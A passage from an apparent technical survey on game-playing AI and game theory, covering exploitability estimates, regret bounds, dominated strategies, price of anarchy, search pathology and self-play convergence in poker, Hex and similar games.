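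Part of that pattern follows from arithmetic. Every three-player cycle that includes a given player has one opponent she beats and one who beats her, so she can't be in more cycles than her wins multiplied by her losses. With 100 opponents, a player who beats 50 and loses to 50 can be in up to 2,500 cycles, while one who beats 95 and loses to 5 can be in at most 475. Some narrowing at the top would appear in any game, so the cycle counts are weaker evidence than they look.

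Some researchers now avoid Elo for this reason. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) ranked search algorithms across more than 400 games using AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization, neither of which assumes that strength is transitive. The rankings are still relative to the 15 existing algorithms in the comparison.

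### Estimating exploitability in large games

Computing an exact best response means going through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, so researchers instead look for an opponent that does well against the strategy being tested. A best response would win at least as much as this opponent, so the opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

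The older method, local best response, applies to poker. It uses the tested player's known strategy to work out which cards she is likely to hold, looks a short way ahead, and assumes that she will call from then on. The other method is to train an opponent, which is an ordinary learning problem once the tested player's strategy is fixed. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network with tree search, much as AlphaZero was trained, but against one fixed player instead of copies of itself. They tested both methods on three simple strategies in two-player hold'em with a restricted set of bets. The figures are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets, and add up both players' shortfalls.

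| Strategy under test | Exact figure | Local best response | Learned best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Each method missed about a third of the available winnings against one of the three opponents. Local best response did well against the player who always calls, because it assumes its opponent will always call. It did badly against random play, which requires looking further ahead to exploit fully. Timbers and colleagues also report that local best response sometimes wins more when it has fewer bets to choose from. A true best response could never do that, since it could ignore the extra bets.

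The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows how misleading a failed search for a winning opponent can be. They trained their own version of AlphaZero and then trained opponents against it at different stages. An opponent learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none learned to beat the versions saved after 100,000 or more. Opponents that could beat these later versions very probably existed, because even with search the agent could beat Stockfish at level 5 but no higher. Timbers and colleagues believe that their learner, which started from random settings, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, by contrast, a learned opponent beat their agent however much search the agent used.

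The method also requires a lot of computation. An exact best response in Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds to compute, and a learned one takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long. The runs on large games used 68 specialised chips for a day. But the amount of training an opponent needs distinguishes the strong chess program with one weakness from the program that always resigns, which exploitability cannot do.

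### Average-case and worst-case closeness

A match score, a rating and an error rate on sampled positions are all averages over some collection of opponents or positions. Exploitability concerns the worst opponent. If *D* is a population of opponents, the two kinds of loss are

average loss = v − average of u(x, y) over opponents y drawn from D,

worst-case loss = v − min over y of u(x, y).

The average loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, so a small exploitability guarantees a small average loss against every population. A player with a small average loss against one population can still have a large average loss against another.

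Suppose a player always loses when her opponent chooses one obscure opening, which one opponent in a thousand does, and draws every other game. If a loss is worth −1 and a draw 0, her average loss is 0.001 a game and her worst-case loss is 1. The average is the right forecast for next month's games if the opponents stay the same, but it will be too low once more opponents learn of the opening and choose it.

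Such gaps have appeared in poker. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, applied local best response to several leading programs, including those that came second and third in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand and so loses an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand. Programs that simplified the game by treating similar cards as identical lost more than 3 big blinds a hand. Local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so the true figures could be higher.

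Researchers often have to rely on average results. Fan and Farina report exact exploitability for their training method in medium-sized games, but for full no-limit hold'em they report a winning record against Slumbot, an established poker program. That record is good evidence about further matches with Slumbot, but it gives no upper bound on how much a different opponent could win.

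## Which guarantees carry over to a nearly optimal player

A theorem about perfect play carries over to a nearly optimal player if its proof still works with "cannot gain more than ε" in place of "cannot gain". It often does, and the conclusion then holds with a calculable error. When the proof fails, it is usually because of a single premise.

### Average payoffs in zero-sum games

Suppose the strategies *x* and *y* form an ε-equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with value *v*. The first player could switch to a minimax strategy, which would bring her at least *v* against *y*. No switch gains her more than ε, so she must already be getting at least v − ε. The second player could likewise switch to his minimax strategy, which holds her to at most *v*. He can't gain more than ε either, so she is getting at most v + ε. Therefore

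v − ε ≤ u(x, y) ≤ v + ε.

The proof needs the game to be zero-sum because it relies on each player having a strategy that secures *v* whatever the other does. It does not depend on the size of the game or the number of equilibria.

The result covers only what these two players earn against each other. If her opponent switches from *y* to a best response to *x*, her payoff falls by at most another ε, so *x* guarantees her at least v − 2ε. She can fall the full 2ε short of v. Suppose she chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a careless one, after which her opponent takes either one penny or two from her. The value is 0. If she is careless and he plans to take one penny, each could gain exactly one penny by changing strategy, so ε is one penny. An opponent who takes two would leave her 2ε below the value.

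### Outcomes that a perfect player avoids

A perfect player never loses a drawn chess position. The maximum rate at which a nearly perfect player loses one depends on the opponent and can be derived from the definitions in a few lines.

Suppose her strategy secures at least v − ε on average against every opponent. Let the bad outcome be worth v − Δ or less, and let *q* be its probability. In chess, an opponent who makes no value-losing mistakes never lets her get more than the value of the position, so every game that avoids the bad outcome is worth at most *v*. Her average payoff is therefore at most

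q(v − Δ) + (1 − q)v = v − qΔ.

It is also at least v − ε, so qΔ ≤ ε, which gives

q ≤ ε/Δ.

If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, then Δ is ½ in a drawn position. If ε is 0.01, she loses at most 2% of her games. This limit can't be lowered, because a player who draws 98% of her games and loses 2% averages 0.49, exactly ε below ½.

The bound is weak when Δ is not much larger than ε. Suppose Othello is scored by the difference in discs, the game's value is 0, and a program's strategy gives up at most one disc on average. Against an opponent who never errs, the program loses by 20 discs or more in at most 5% of games, but it could lose by two discs in half of them.

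The proof requires that she score no more than *v* in every single game, which is stronger than requiring her *average* to be at most *v*. Two players who throw rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each have an ε of 0, yet each loses a third of the rounds, because wins make up for the losses. The bound fails in poker for the same reason. It holds in games like chess, where there is no chance or hidden information and a perfect opponent can keep her from scoring more than *v* in any game.

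This premise also fails if the opponent makes mistakes, because a game can then be worth 1, so the player's average is at most 1 − *q*. That average must still be at least 0.49, which shows only that *q* is at most 51%.

A nearly optimal player can lose more than half her games to an opponent who blunders. Suppose Black blunders in a drawn position, leaving White with one winning move and one losing move, and White picks the losing move with probability 0.51. She averages 0.49 in this line. If she plays perfectly everywhere else, no opponent can hold her below 0.49, so her exploitability is only 0.01.

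Her win rate limits how often she can lose. If she wins with probability *w* and loses with probability *q*, her average score is ½ + (*w* − *q*)/2. That average is at least 0.49, so *q* is at most *w* + 0.02. For example, if she wins 1% of her games against an opponent, she loses at most 3%.

Someone who cares only about losses can restore the 2% limit by scoring a win as ½, the same as a draw. No game is then worth more than *v*, whoever the opponent is, so the original proof applies to everyone. The careless White player above has an exploitability of 0.255 under this scoring, which is consistent with her losing 51% of her games. To estimate this exploitability for a real program, researchers could train an adversary that is rewarded only for winning.

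### External regret and swap regret

An action is strictly dominated if some other action does better whatever the other players do. A player who maximises her payoff never chooses one. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, so she chooses an action that is always worse than another by at least *d* with probability at most ε/d. The bound holds whatever strategies her opponents use, because her payoff from the dominated action is at least *d* lower against all of them.

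Many learning programs come with a guarantee about regret instead of ε. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by following some other rule over the same history of play, and its meaning depends on the rule. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews two versions. External regret compares the player with the best single action, played in every round:

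external regret = max over actions a of (1/n) Σᵢ [u(a, bᵢ) − u(aᵢ, bᵢ)],

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are what the player and her opponent did in round *i* of *n*. Swap regret, also called internal regret, lets the alternative depend on what she actually played. A rule *f* names a replacement for each action, such as "paper whenever I threw rock":

swap regret = max over rules f of (1/n) Σᵢ [u(f(aᵢ), bᵢ) − u(aᵢ, bᵢ)].

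External regret and swap regret can differ as much as the payoffs allow. Suppose two players both repeat the sequence rock, paper, scissors, so every round is a draw. Always throwing any one move would have won a third of the rounds, lost a third and drawn a third, for an average payoff of 0. The external regret is therefore 0. But replacing every rock with paper, every paper with scissors and every scissors with rock would have won every round, so the swap regret is 1 per round.

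In a zero-sum game with value *v*, a player with average external regret *r* earns an average of at least *v* − *r* per round, as Blum and Mansour show in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. Whatever mixture of actions her opponent has used over all the rounds, some fixed action would have averaged at least *v* against it, and she averaged at most *r* less than that action.

A player with low external regret can still play dominated actions. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a game with this structure. Two friends try to meet every day, at either the café or the library. Meeting is worth 1 to each of them, and arriving late lowers a friend's own payoff by 0.1 whatever the other does. They alternate between the two places together, and both are late every day, so each gets 0.9 a day. Always going to the same place on time would average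 only 0.5, because the other friend is there every second day. No fixed action does better than what they do, so neither has any external regret, although every action they take is strictly dominated.

Swap regret picks up the mistake. Replacing "café, late" with "café, on time", and likewise for the library, gains 0.1 a day. Blum and Mansour turn this into a general limit. If a player spends a fraction *w* of the rounds on actions that are dominated by at least *d*, replacing each with the action that dominates it gains at least *wd* per round. With an average swap regret of *r*, therefore,

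w ≤ r/d.

A swap regret of 0.001 per round means that she plays actions dominated by 0.1 or more in at most 1% of rounds.

A learner with low external regret may still avoid dominated actions because of how it chooses. One standard method, exponential weights, gives each action a weight that grows with its total past payoff and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. If each point of payoff multiplies the weight by 1.1, a dominated action that always yields at least 0.1 less than another will be at least 100 points behind after 1,000 rounds, and its weight will be less than one ten-thousandth of the other action's.

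Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove a similar result for a class of methods that includes regret matching. Regret matching chooses only actions with positive regret, meaning those that would have earned the player more if she had always played them. Once the largest regret is below *d*, every action with positive regret earns within *d* of the best reply to the opponent's average play. An action dominated by a margin of *d* never comes that close, so the player stops choosing it.

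Low swap regret is harder to guarantee than low external regret, but not much harder when there are few actions. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bounds in Hartline's review guarantee an external regret of 0.01 after about 92,000 rounds and a swap regret of 0.01 after about 920,000. The usual construction, due to Blum and Mansour, runs one external-regret learner for each action. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner for rock ensures that no other throw would have done better in the rounds in which the player throws rock. The bounds get worse as the number of actions grows, which would be a serious problem in a large game. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a finite set of actions by showing that wherever some method achieves vanishing external regret, another achieves vanishing swap regret.

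### Dominated strategies that survive

The classic positive result on learning and dominated strategies is in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1991). It covers players who eventually choose only near-best replies to some forecast of the others' play that gives almost no weight to strategies nobody has used for a long time. A strictly dominated strategy is not a near-best reply to any forecast, so players drop it. Forecasts then give it almost no weight, which may make other strategies dominated, and players drop those too.

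The premise is that players end up close to the *best* reply. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, studied large populations whose members often settle for a reply that is better than their current one but not the best. In one of their models, an agent occasionally compares her strategy with another and switches if the other currently has a higher payoff, at a rate proportional to the difference. The agents play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which losing lowers a player's payoff more than winning raises it. In this game the population cycles endlessly, with many agents playing rock, then many playing paper, and so on.

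Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of scissors that always pays slightly less than scissors. Whenever paper is common, the twin pays better than paper, and agents switch to it. Agents who play the twin also switch to scissors, but slowly, because the difference in payoff is small. By the time many of them have switched, the mix of strategies in the population has changed. From most starting points, the share of agents playing the twin never falls below some positive level, and it rises above one sixth infinitely many times.

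The main theorem extends this to every process that meets four conditions. The process must respond continuously to payoffs and to the state of the population. Away from equilibrium, strategies with higher payoffs must tend to grow faster. The population must keep changing as long as anyone could gain by switching. And if the best reply is a strategy that nobody uses, some agents must start using it. Pure imitation fails the last condition because nobody can copy an unused strategy. Economists had already proved that one standard form of pure imitation eliminates dominated strategies. But the theorem applies if agents imitate almost all the time and only occasionally try something new. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, later found that even pure imitation can preserve dominated strategies if the way agents choose whom to copy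 favours rare strategies or common ones.

Dominated strategies survive in Hofbauer and Sandholm's models only while play keeps changing. If play settles down, payoffs stop changing, and even simple rules of thumb find the best strategy. The proofs also concern agents who don't recognise dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that someone who noticed a strategy was dominated would avoid it, but they doubt that players in large, complicated games would always notice. Their simulations suggest that dominated strategies can survive even when the difference in payoff isn't tiny.

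Weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, are even harder to rule out. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) point out in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* that a rational player may try one to learn how her opponents play. She may also have too little data to be sure that her opponents won't use a particular strategy, even if they never do.

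### Total cost when many players share resources

Some guarantees concern a whole group and can hold even when the game is not zero-sum. The *price of anarchy* measures how much a group loses because each member acts in her own interest. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any outcome. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, asked when an upper bound on this ratio also holds for players who haven't reached an equilibrium.

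Write Cᵢ(s) for player *i*'s cost in outcome *s*, and C(s) for the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes *s* and *s\**,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

Each term on the left is what player *i* would pay if she alone switched to her part of *s\** while everyone else stayed with *s*. Now let *s* be an equilibrium and *s\** the cheapest outcome. No player gains by switching, so

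C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

If μ is less than 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s\*).

The proof uses the equilibrium only once for each player, to show that she doesn't gain by switching to *s\*ᵢ*, an action fixed in advance regardless of what the others do. If the players meet repeatedly, low external regret guarantees almost the same thing, because it means no fixed action would have done much better on average. The bound therefore extends to learners, with an error term of 1/(1 − μ) times the sum of their average regrets. Low external regret is enough here, even though it allowed the two friends to be late every day.

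The standard application is to congestion games, in which players choose sets of links in a network and a link used by *x* players costs each of them ax + b, with *a* and *b* not negative. Suppose *z* players use a link in outcome *s* and *y* players use it in *s\**. In the sum on the left of the smoothness condition, the link appears *y* times, each time with at most z + 1 users. For all non-negative whole numbers,

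y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²,

and adding this up over the links shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The total cost is therefore at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2 times the minimum.

Three players and six links are enough to reach the limit. Call the links A₁, A₂, A₃, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and suppose each user of a link pays 1 for every player on it, including herself. Player 1 can take the short route A₁, B₁ or the long route A₂, B₂, B₃. Players 2 and 3 have the same options with the link numbers shifted by one and two, wrapping from 3 back to 1. If everyone takes the short route, each pays 2 and the total is 6, which is the minimum. If everyone takes the long route, each A link has one user and each B link has two, so each player pays 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. A player who switched to her short route would share its A link with one player and its B link with two, so she would still pay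 2 + 3 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is exactly 5/2 times the minimum. If the three players were learners with an average regret of 0.1 each, their total cost could average at most 15 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 15.45.

Roughgarden also extends the bound to approximate equilibria. If no player could lower their cost by a factor of more than 1 + ε by changing only their own strategy, the bound for these congestion games is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). This is about 2.9 when ε is 0.1 and 10 when ε is 1, and the proof gives no bound once ε reaches 2.

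Some limits on the price of anarchy don't extend this way. When each player chooses one of several parallel links with costs of the form ax + b, the cost of the worst equilibrium without randomisation is 4/3 times the minimum. The known proofs of that figure use more than the fact that no player gains by switching to *s\*ᵢ*, and the ratio can be higher for equilibria with randomisation.

Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six links, in which the cost of using a link is the number of players on it. In every equilibrium without randomisation, the players take four different links and each has a cost of 1. Learners can do worse without having any regret. Suppose the links are numbered 0 to 5, and in each round the players use only the even links or only the odd ones, with two players sharing a link and the other two alone. If they cycle through all such arrangements, each player's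 average cost is 3/2, and always using any one link would also have given her an average of 3/2. A forecast that each player's cost is 1 would be too low by 1/2, but the 5/2 limit still holds.

### Searching deeper with noisy evaluations

All of these results start from a measured property of the player, such as a small ε or a low regret. A program does not get these guarantees just by using the same procedure as a perfect player. Chess programs, for example, apply backward induction, but they stop after a certain number of moves and use estimates in place of exact values. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, deeper search has almost always led to better moves in popular games such as chess and checkers, but in the early 1980s Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered infinitely many games in which deeper search leads to worse play. Researchers call this *game-tree pathology*.

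Minimax search can amplify evaluation errors. Suppose every position has two legal moves, and the program's evaluation mistakes a won position for a lost one, or the reverse, 10% of the time, independently for each position. A position is lost for the side to move only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the program misjudges either of these, it will wrongly rate the move leading there as winning. Its chance of misjudging the lost position is therefore 1 − 0.9² = 19%, almost twice the original error rate. Minimax picks the move with the best evaluation, so it tends to pick moves that were rated too highly.

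Won positions are less affected, because there may be two winning moves and the program needs to find only one. Whether the errors grow overall depends on how wins and losses are distributed. Suppose each position at the end of the search is won for the side to move with probability 0.618, independently of the others, which keeps the share of won positions the same at every level of the tree. The program's chance of misjudging the position it starts from is then as follows.

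| Moves searched ahead | Chance of misjudging the position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 32% |
| 10 | 39% |

At ten moves the program does slightly worse than calling every position won, a rule that is wrong 38% of the time. Each step of the calculation is correct, but backward induction treats the inexact numbers at the bottom of the tree as exact values.

The model makes two assumptions that fit real games badly. One is that the values of neighboring positions are independent. In chess, positions a move apart usually have much in common, and a player who is a rook up is probably still winning after most of her legal moves. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both moves from any position always lead to the same result, while the evaluation errors stay independent. To misjudge a won position, the program must now misread both of the lost positions that follow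 it, which has a probability of 0.1² = 1%. Lost positions still have an error rate of 19%. One level further up, the rates are 3.6% for won positions and 2.0% for lost ones, so two moves of search have cut the error from 10% to less than 4%. The choice of move would never matter in such a game, so real games must lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

The other doubtful assumption is that every evaluation has the same chance of being wrong. Real evaluations are more likely to misjudge a close position than one where a side is far ahead. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) gives positions real-number values instead of wins and losses, and finds that a suitable model of the evaluation error is enough to remove the pathology.

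Even so, the problem does occur in real games. In experiments reported in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found pathological situations, where deeper search leads to worse moves, in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-person sliding-tile puzzle. They concluded that the problem is more common than researchers had thought. If a program has played better with deeper search, that is therefore good evidence about its games as a whole, but deeper search may still choose the worse move in a particular position.

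## What self-play is proved to learn, and how exploitable the results are

A program that trains by self-play faces an opponent that changes as fast as it does. Several theorems guarantee that this training approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Most of them apply to the average of all the strategies used during training, and nearly all assume exact calculations, which a neural network can only approximate.

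### Why the average approaches equilibrium

Suppose two players meet for *T* rounds, using strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of these strategies, and ū the first player's average payoff. Payoffs average in the same way as strategies do, so the fixed action that would have done best over the *T* rounds is a best response to ȳ. The players' average external regrets are therefore

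r₁ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − ū,

r₂ = ū − min over y of u(x̄, y).

Adding the two lines cancels ū:

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) = r₁ + r₂.

The left side is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. Neither player can gain more than r₁ + r₂ by deviating from (x̄, ȳ), so the average strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε = r₁ + r₂. If both regrets are 0.01, ε is 0.02. The proof works only in zero-sum games, because ū cancels only if one player's payoff is the negative of the other's.

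The latest strategies, x_T and y_T, can still be very easy to exploit. The two players who repeat rock, paper, scissors in step have no external regret, and their average strategy, which plays each throw one third of the time, is unexploitable. But in any given round, each player's strategy is a single fixed throw, which always loses to the right reply.

Learners that change their strategies gradually can cycle too. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (2018), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied idealised, continuously updating versions of a family of low-regret methods that includes exponential weights. They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, then from almost any starting point the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

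Matching pennies is small enough to show why. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the first and second player show heads. Under continuous exponential weights, log(p/(1 − p)) rises at the rate 2(2q − 1) and log(q/(1 − q)) falls at the rate 2(2p − 1). A little calculus then shows that the product

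p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

never changes. At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, the product has its largest value, 1/16. If play starts at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the product is 0.04 and stays there, so the players circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it. All the while, the two best responses would win a combined 0.6 to 0.89 a round.

Over one full circle, *q* averages exactly one half, its equilibrium value, because log(p/(1 − p)) returns to where it started and so its rate of change averages zero. Real programs update in separate steps, and in this game each step lands slightly outside the circle, so the latest strategies drift further from equilibrium.

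### What each method guarantees

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is the oldest of these methods. In each round, both players choose a best response to the average of the other's past play. The exploitability of the averages tends to zero, but often slowly. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors and change throws only when another would do strictly better. They throw rock once and then paper three times, and from then on each run is three rounds longer than the last, with scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on. They need about 6,700 rounds to bring the exploitability of their average down to 0.01, and even then their latest throw is as exploitable as their first.

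Double oracle also collects best responses. At each step, it makes a table of how the collected strategies do against one another, finds equilibrium weights for them, and adds a best response to that weighted mixture. Starting from rock, it adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium weights are then one third each. It can also be slow in larger games.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the standard method for solving poker games. It runs a separate regret minimiser, usually regret matching, at every information state, which is everything a player knows when she has to act, such as her own cards and the bets so far. CFR weights the payoffs at each information state by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach it. With these weights, a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at her information states, so the players'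 average strategies approach equilibrium if all these regrets shrink.

The average has to be taken over whole games, as if a player picked one past version at random before each game and followed it to the end. Suppose one version always reaches a certain situation and always bets there, while another reaches it in one game out of a hundred and never bets there. The average of the two bets 99% of the time in that situation, not 50%.

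Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that none of these three methods guarantees anything about the latest strategy. Regularised methods do, because they add a pull towards some fixed strategy. In magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, the next strategy is the π that maximises

average of q(a) when π chooses a − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t),

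where q(a) is the estimated value of action *a*, π_t is the current strategy, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term favours actions that do well. The second pulls the strategy towards the "magnet" ρ, usually the strategy that plays every action equally often, and the third keeps each step small.

In matching pennies, the pull makes the players' strategies spiral in toward the equilibrium instead of drifting away from it. Near the equilibrium, with a step size η of 0.1 and no pull, each update increases the distance from equilibrium by about 0.5%. With the same step size and a pull strength α of 0.1, each update reduces the distance by about 0.5%, so it halves roughly every 140 updates.

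However, the method approaches a *regularised* equilibrium, in which players still choose inferior actions too often. With a uniform magnet and α at 0.1, a player with two options chooses the worse one 27% of the time if it is worth 0.1 less. In a game where each player makes one choice among *n* actions, nobody can gain more than α ln n by leaving the regularised equilibrium. This limit is 0.055 for three actions and an α of 0.05. Reducing α during training reduces the bias.

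Sokota and colleagues proved that the latest strategy converges when the program updates its strategy for the whole game at once, using exact payoffs. They did not prove this for the version that works like ordinary reinforcement learning, but in experiments it did about as well as CFR in small games. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, 2025) gives the first such proof for a policy gradient method, which learns by making successful actions more likely. It guarantees that the best strategy found during training approaches a regularised equilibrium. This is weaker than a guarantee for the latest strategy, because someone still has to identify the best one.

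| Method | Which strategy approaches equilibrium | Kind of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Average of the best responses so far | Nash |
| Double oracle | Equilibrium mixture of the collected strategies | Nash |
| CFR | Average of the strategies so far | Nash |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Latest | Regularised |
| Liu's policy gradient | Best found during training | Regularised |

### What changes with neural networks

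Large games have too many information states for a program to store a separate strategy for each, so it uses a neural network to generalise from those it has encountered. Several premises of the theorems then no longer hold.

Fictitious play and double oracle require exact best responses. Their neural versions use reinforcement learning to train approximate ones, which means solving a full learning problem in every round. If the training misses a weakness, the procedure continues without accounting for it. The failed opponents in the chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues show how easily training can miss one.

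CFR needs feedback from every information state. A program that learns from sampled games reaches some states rarely, and the usual correction is to divide each payoff by the probability of having sampled it. The payoff from a line of play with a probability of one in 1,000 is then multiplied by 1,000, and networks learn badly from feedback that varies so widely. ESCHER, a newer neural version of CFR, avoids the correction by choosing actions uniformly at random while it gathers data. But if a line involves six choices among ten actions each, random choice follows it only once in a million games, so the program may gather little data on the play that matters.

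The theorems also assume exact payoffs. If a learner's estimate of each action's payoff can be off by δ, its true regret can exceed its measured regret by 2δ, however long it trains. Two learners with errors of up to 0.02 could therefore have a combined exploitability of 0.08 even if both measure zero regret. Averaging is also difficult, because a program can't easily store every past version of a large network. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains a second network to imitate the average, but that network makes its own errors.

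### Seven algorithms on five games

Until recently, researchers could seldom tell how much these broken premises mattered. They measured exact exploitability in small games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, but for larger games they relied on matches between programs. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One game is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and the other four are tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex with the opponent's moves hidden, each under two sets of rules. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

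They compared seven algorithms. NFSP comes from fictitious play, PSRO from double oracle and ESCHER from CFR. R-NaD is a regularised method that other researchers developed for the board game Stratego. The other three, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, are generic policy gradient methods. PPO, the best known, is a standard method for single-player problems.

For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three runs each, then ran each of the best five settings ten more times with new random seeds. This made 7,000 runs of ten million steps each. None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic ones in any game. NFSP and R-NaD matched them or came close in a few cases, but ESCHER was never competitive.

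PSRO did especially badly. In these games, an exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every game. At least half of the PSRO settings in the first stage had an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher in each of the four board games, and the cut-off for the best tenth was still 0.72 to 0.80. Training each best response for up to 20 times as long didn't help. PSRO's few successes came in classical dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. The first player can force a win in that game without randomising, so a single well-chosen strategy is enough.

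For magnetic mirror descent, Rudolph and colleagues report figures of about 0.14 in classical phantom tic-tac-toe and about 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex. Fan and Farina later got lower numbers when they trained several generic methods on three of the games, with a different network and more tuning. The table compares Fan and Farina's results, at each method's best regularisation strength, with those of methods that Rudolph and colleagues ran for 512 rounds. Those runs used exact calculations and a separate entry for every information state.

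| Method | Strategy stored in | Abrupt dark Hex | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | table | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| CFR | table | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Discounted CFR | table | 0.0010 | 0.0004 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | network | 0.115 | 0.113 |
| PPO | network | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| MAPPO | network | 0.095 | 0.103 |
| VRPO | network | 0.086 | 0.089 |

The exploitability figures for tabular methods may be the sum of the two players' shortfalls, while the other figures are averages, but halving the tabular figures would change little. Discounted CFR, which gives less weight to early rounds, is at least about a hundred times less exploitable than the networks. So CFR works very well in these games when its assumptions hold, and ESCHER's failure must come from what it changes to use a network. The networks are still fairly hard to beat, since a best response to an exploitability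 of 0.086 in abrupt dark Hex, which has no draws, wins only about 54% of its games.

The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the five games are very similar. The researchers tested the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and the algorithms seemed to be still improving when training stopped. The researchers had predicted the result and tuned the algorithms on both sides of the comparison, so they published every run.

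Equilibrium theory may still be useful for training despite this result. Performance depended heavily on the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random, which acts much like the pull towards a uniform magnet. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, which may explain why PPO had looked so weak in earlier comparisons. A tuned PPO is close to magnetic mirror descent, so the theory of regularised methods probably explains some of its success. However, Fan and Farina confirm that no general convergence theorem exists for PPO with neural networks, or for their own method.

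### Noise that remains at equilibrium

That method, VRPO, addresses a problem with how PPO estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the player's average choice. PPO normally bases this estimate on how the rest of the game went, including the players' later random choices. In a one-player problem, these choices become less random as the player settles on the best actions, but in a game such as matching pennies they must stay random.

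Suppose the first player chooses heads and the second then chooses heads or tails at random, without seeing the first coin. Heads has an advantage of 0, but PPO's estimate is +1 or −1 depending on the second coin, even if PPO uses the exact value of every position. VRPO trains a network that takes both players' hidden information as input and estimates the value of each possible action. VRPO then averages over the actions the second player might have taken, so with accurate values the estimate is always 0.

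Fan and Farina report that VRPO lowers exploitability by more than 15% compared with every other method they tested when all methods share the same settings. When each method uses its best regularisation strength, VRPO's improvement over the best other method is about 9% in abrupt dark Hex, 14% in phantom tic-tac-toe and 3% in liar's dice, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. VRPO is also more sensitive to regularisation strength. With the weakest regularisation tested, it was more exploitable than every other method in all three games. Better advantage estimates seem to help, but they only slightly narrow the gap with solvers that use tables.

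### Poker and Stratego

In two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, a computer can still go through every decision. Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin did so with a faster version of CFR. Their strategy, published in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), has an exploitability of just under 0.001 big blinds a hand. They called the game "essentially" solved because someone who played a best response against the strategy for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and twelve hours a day, could not reliably tell her winnings from luck.

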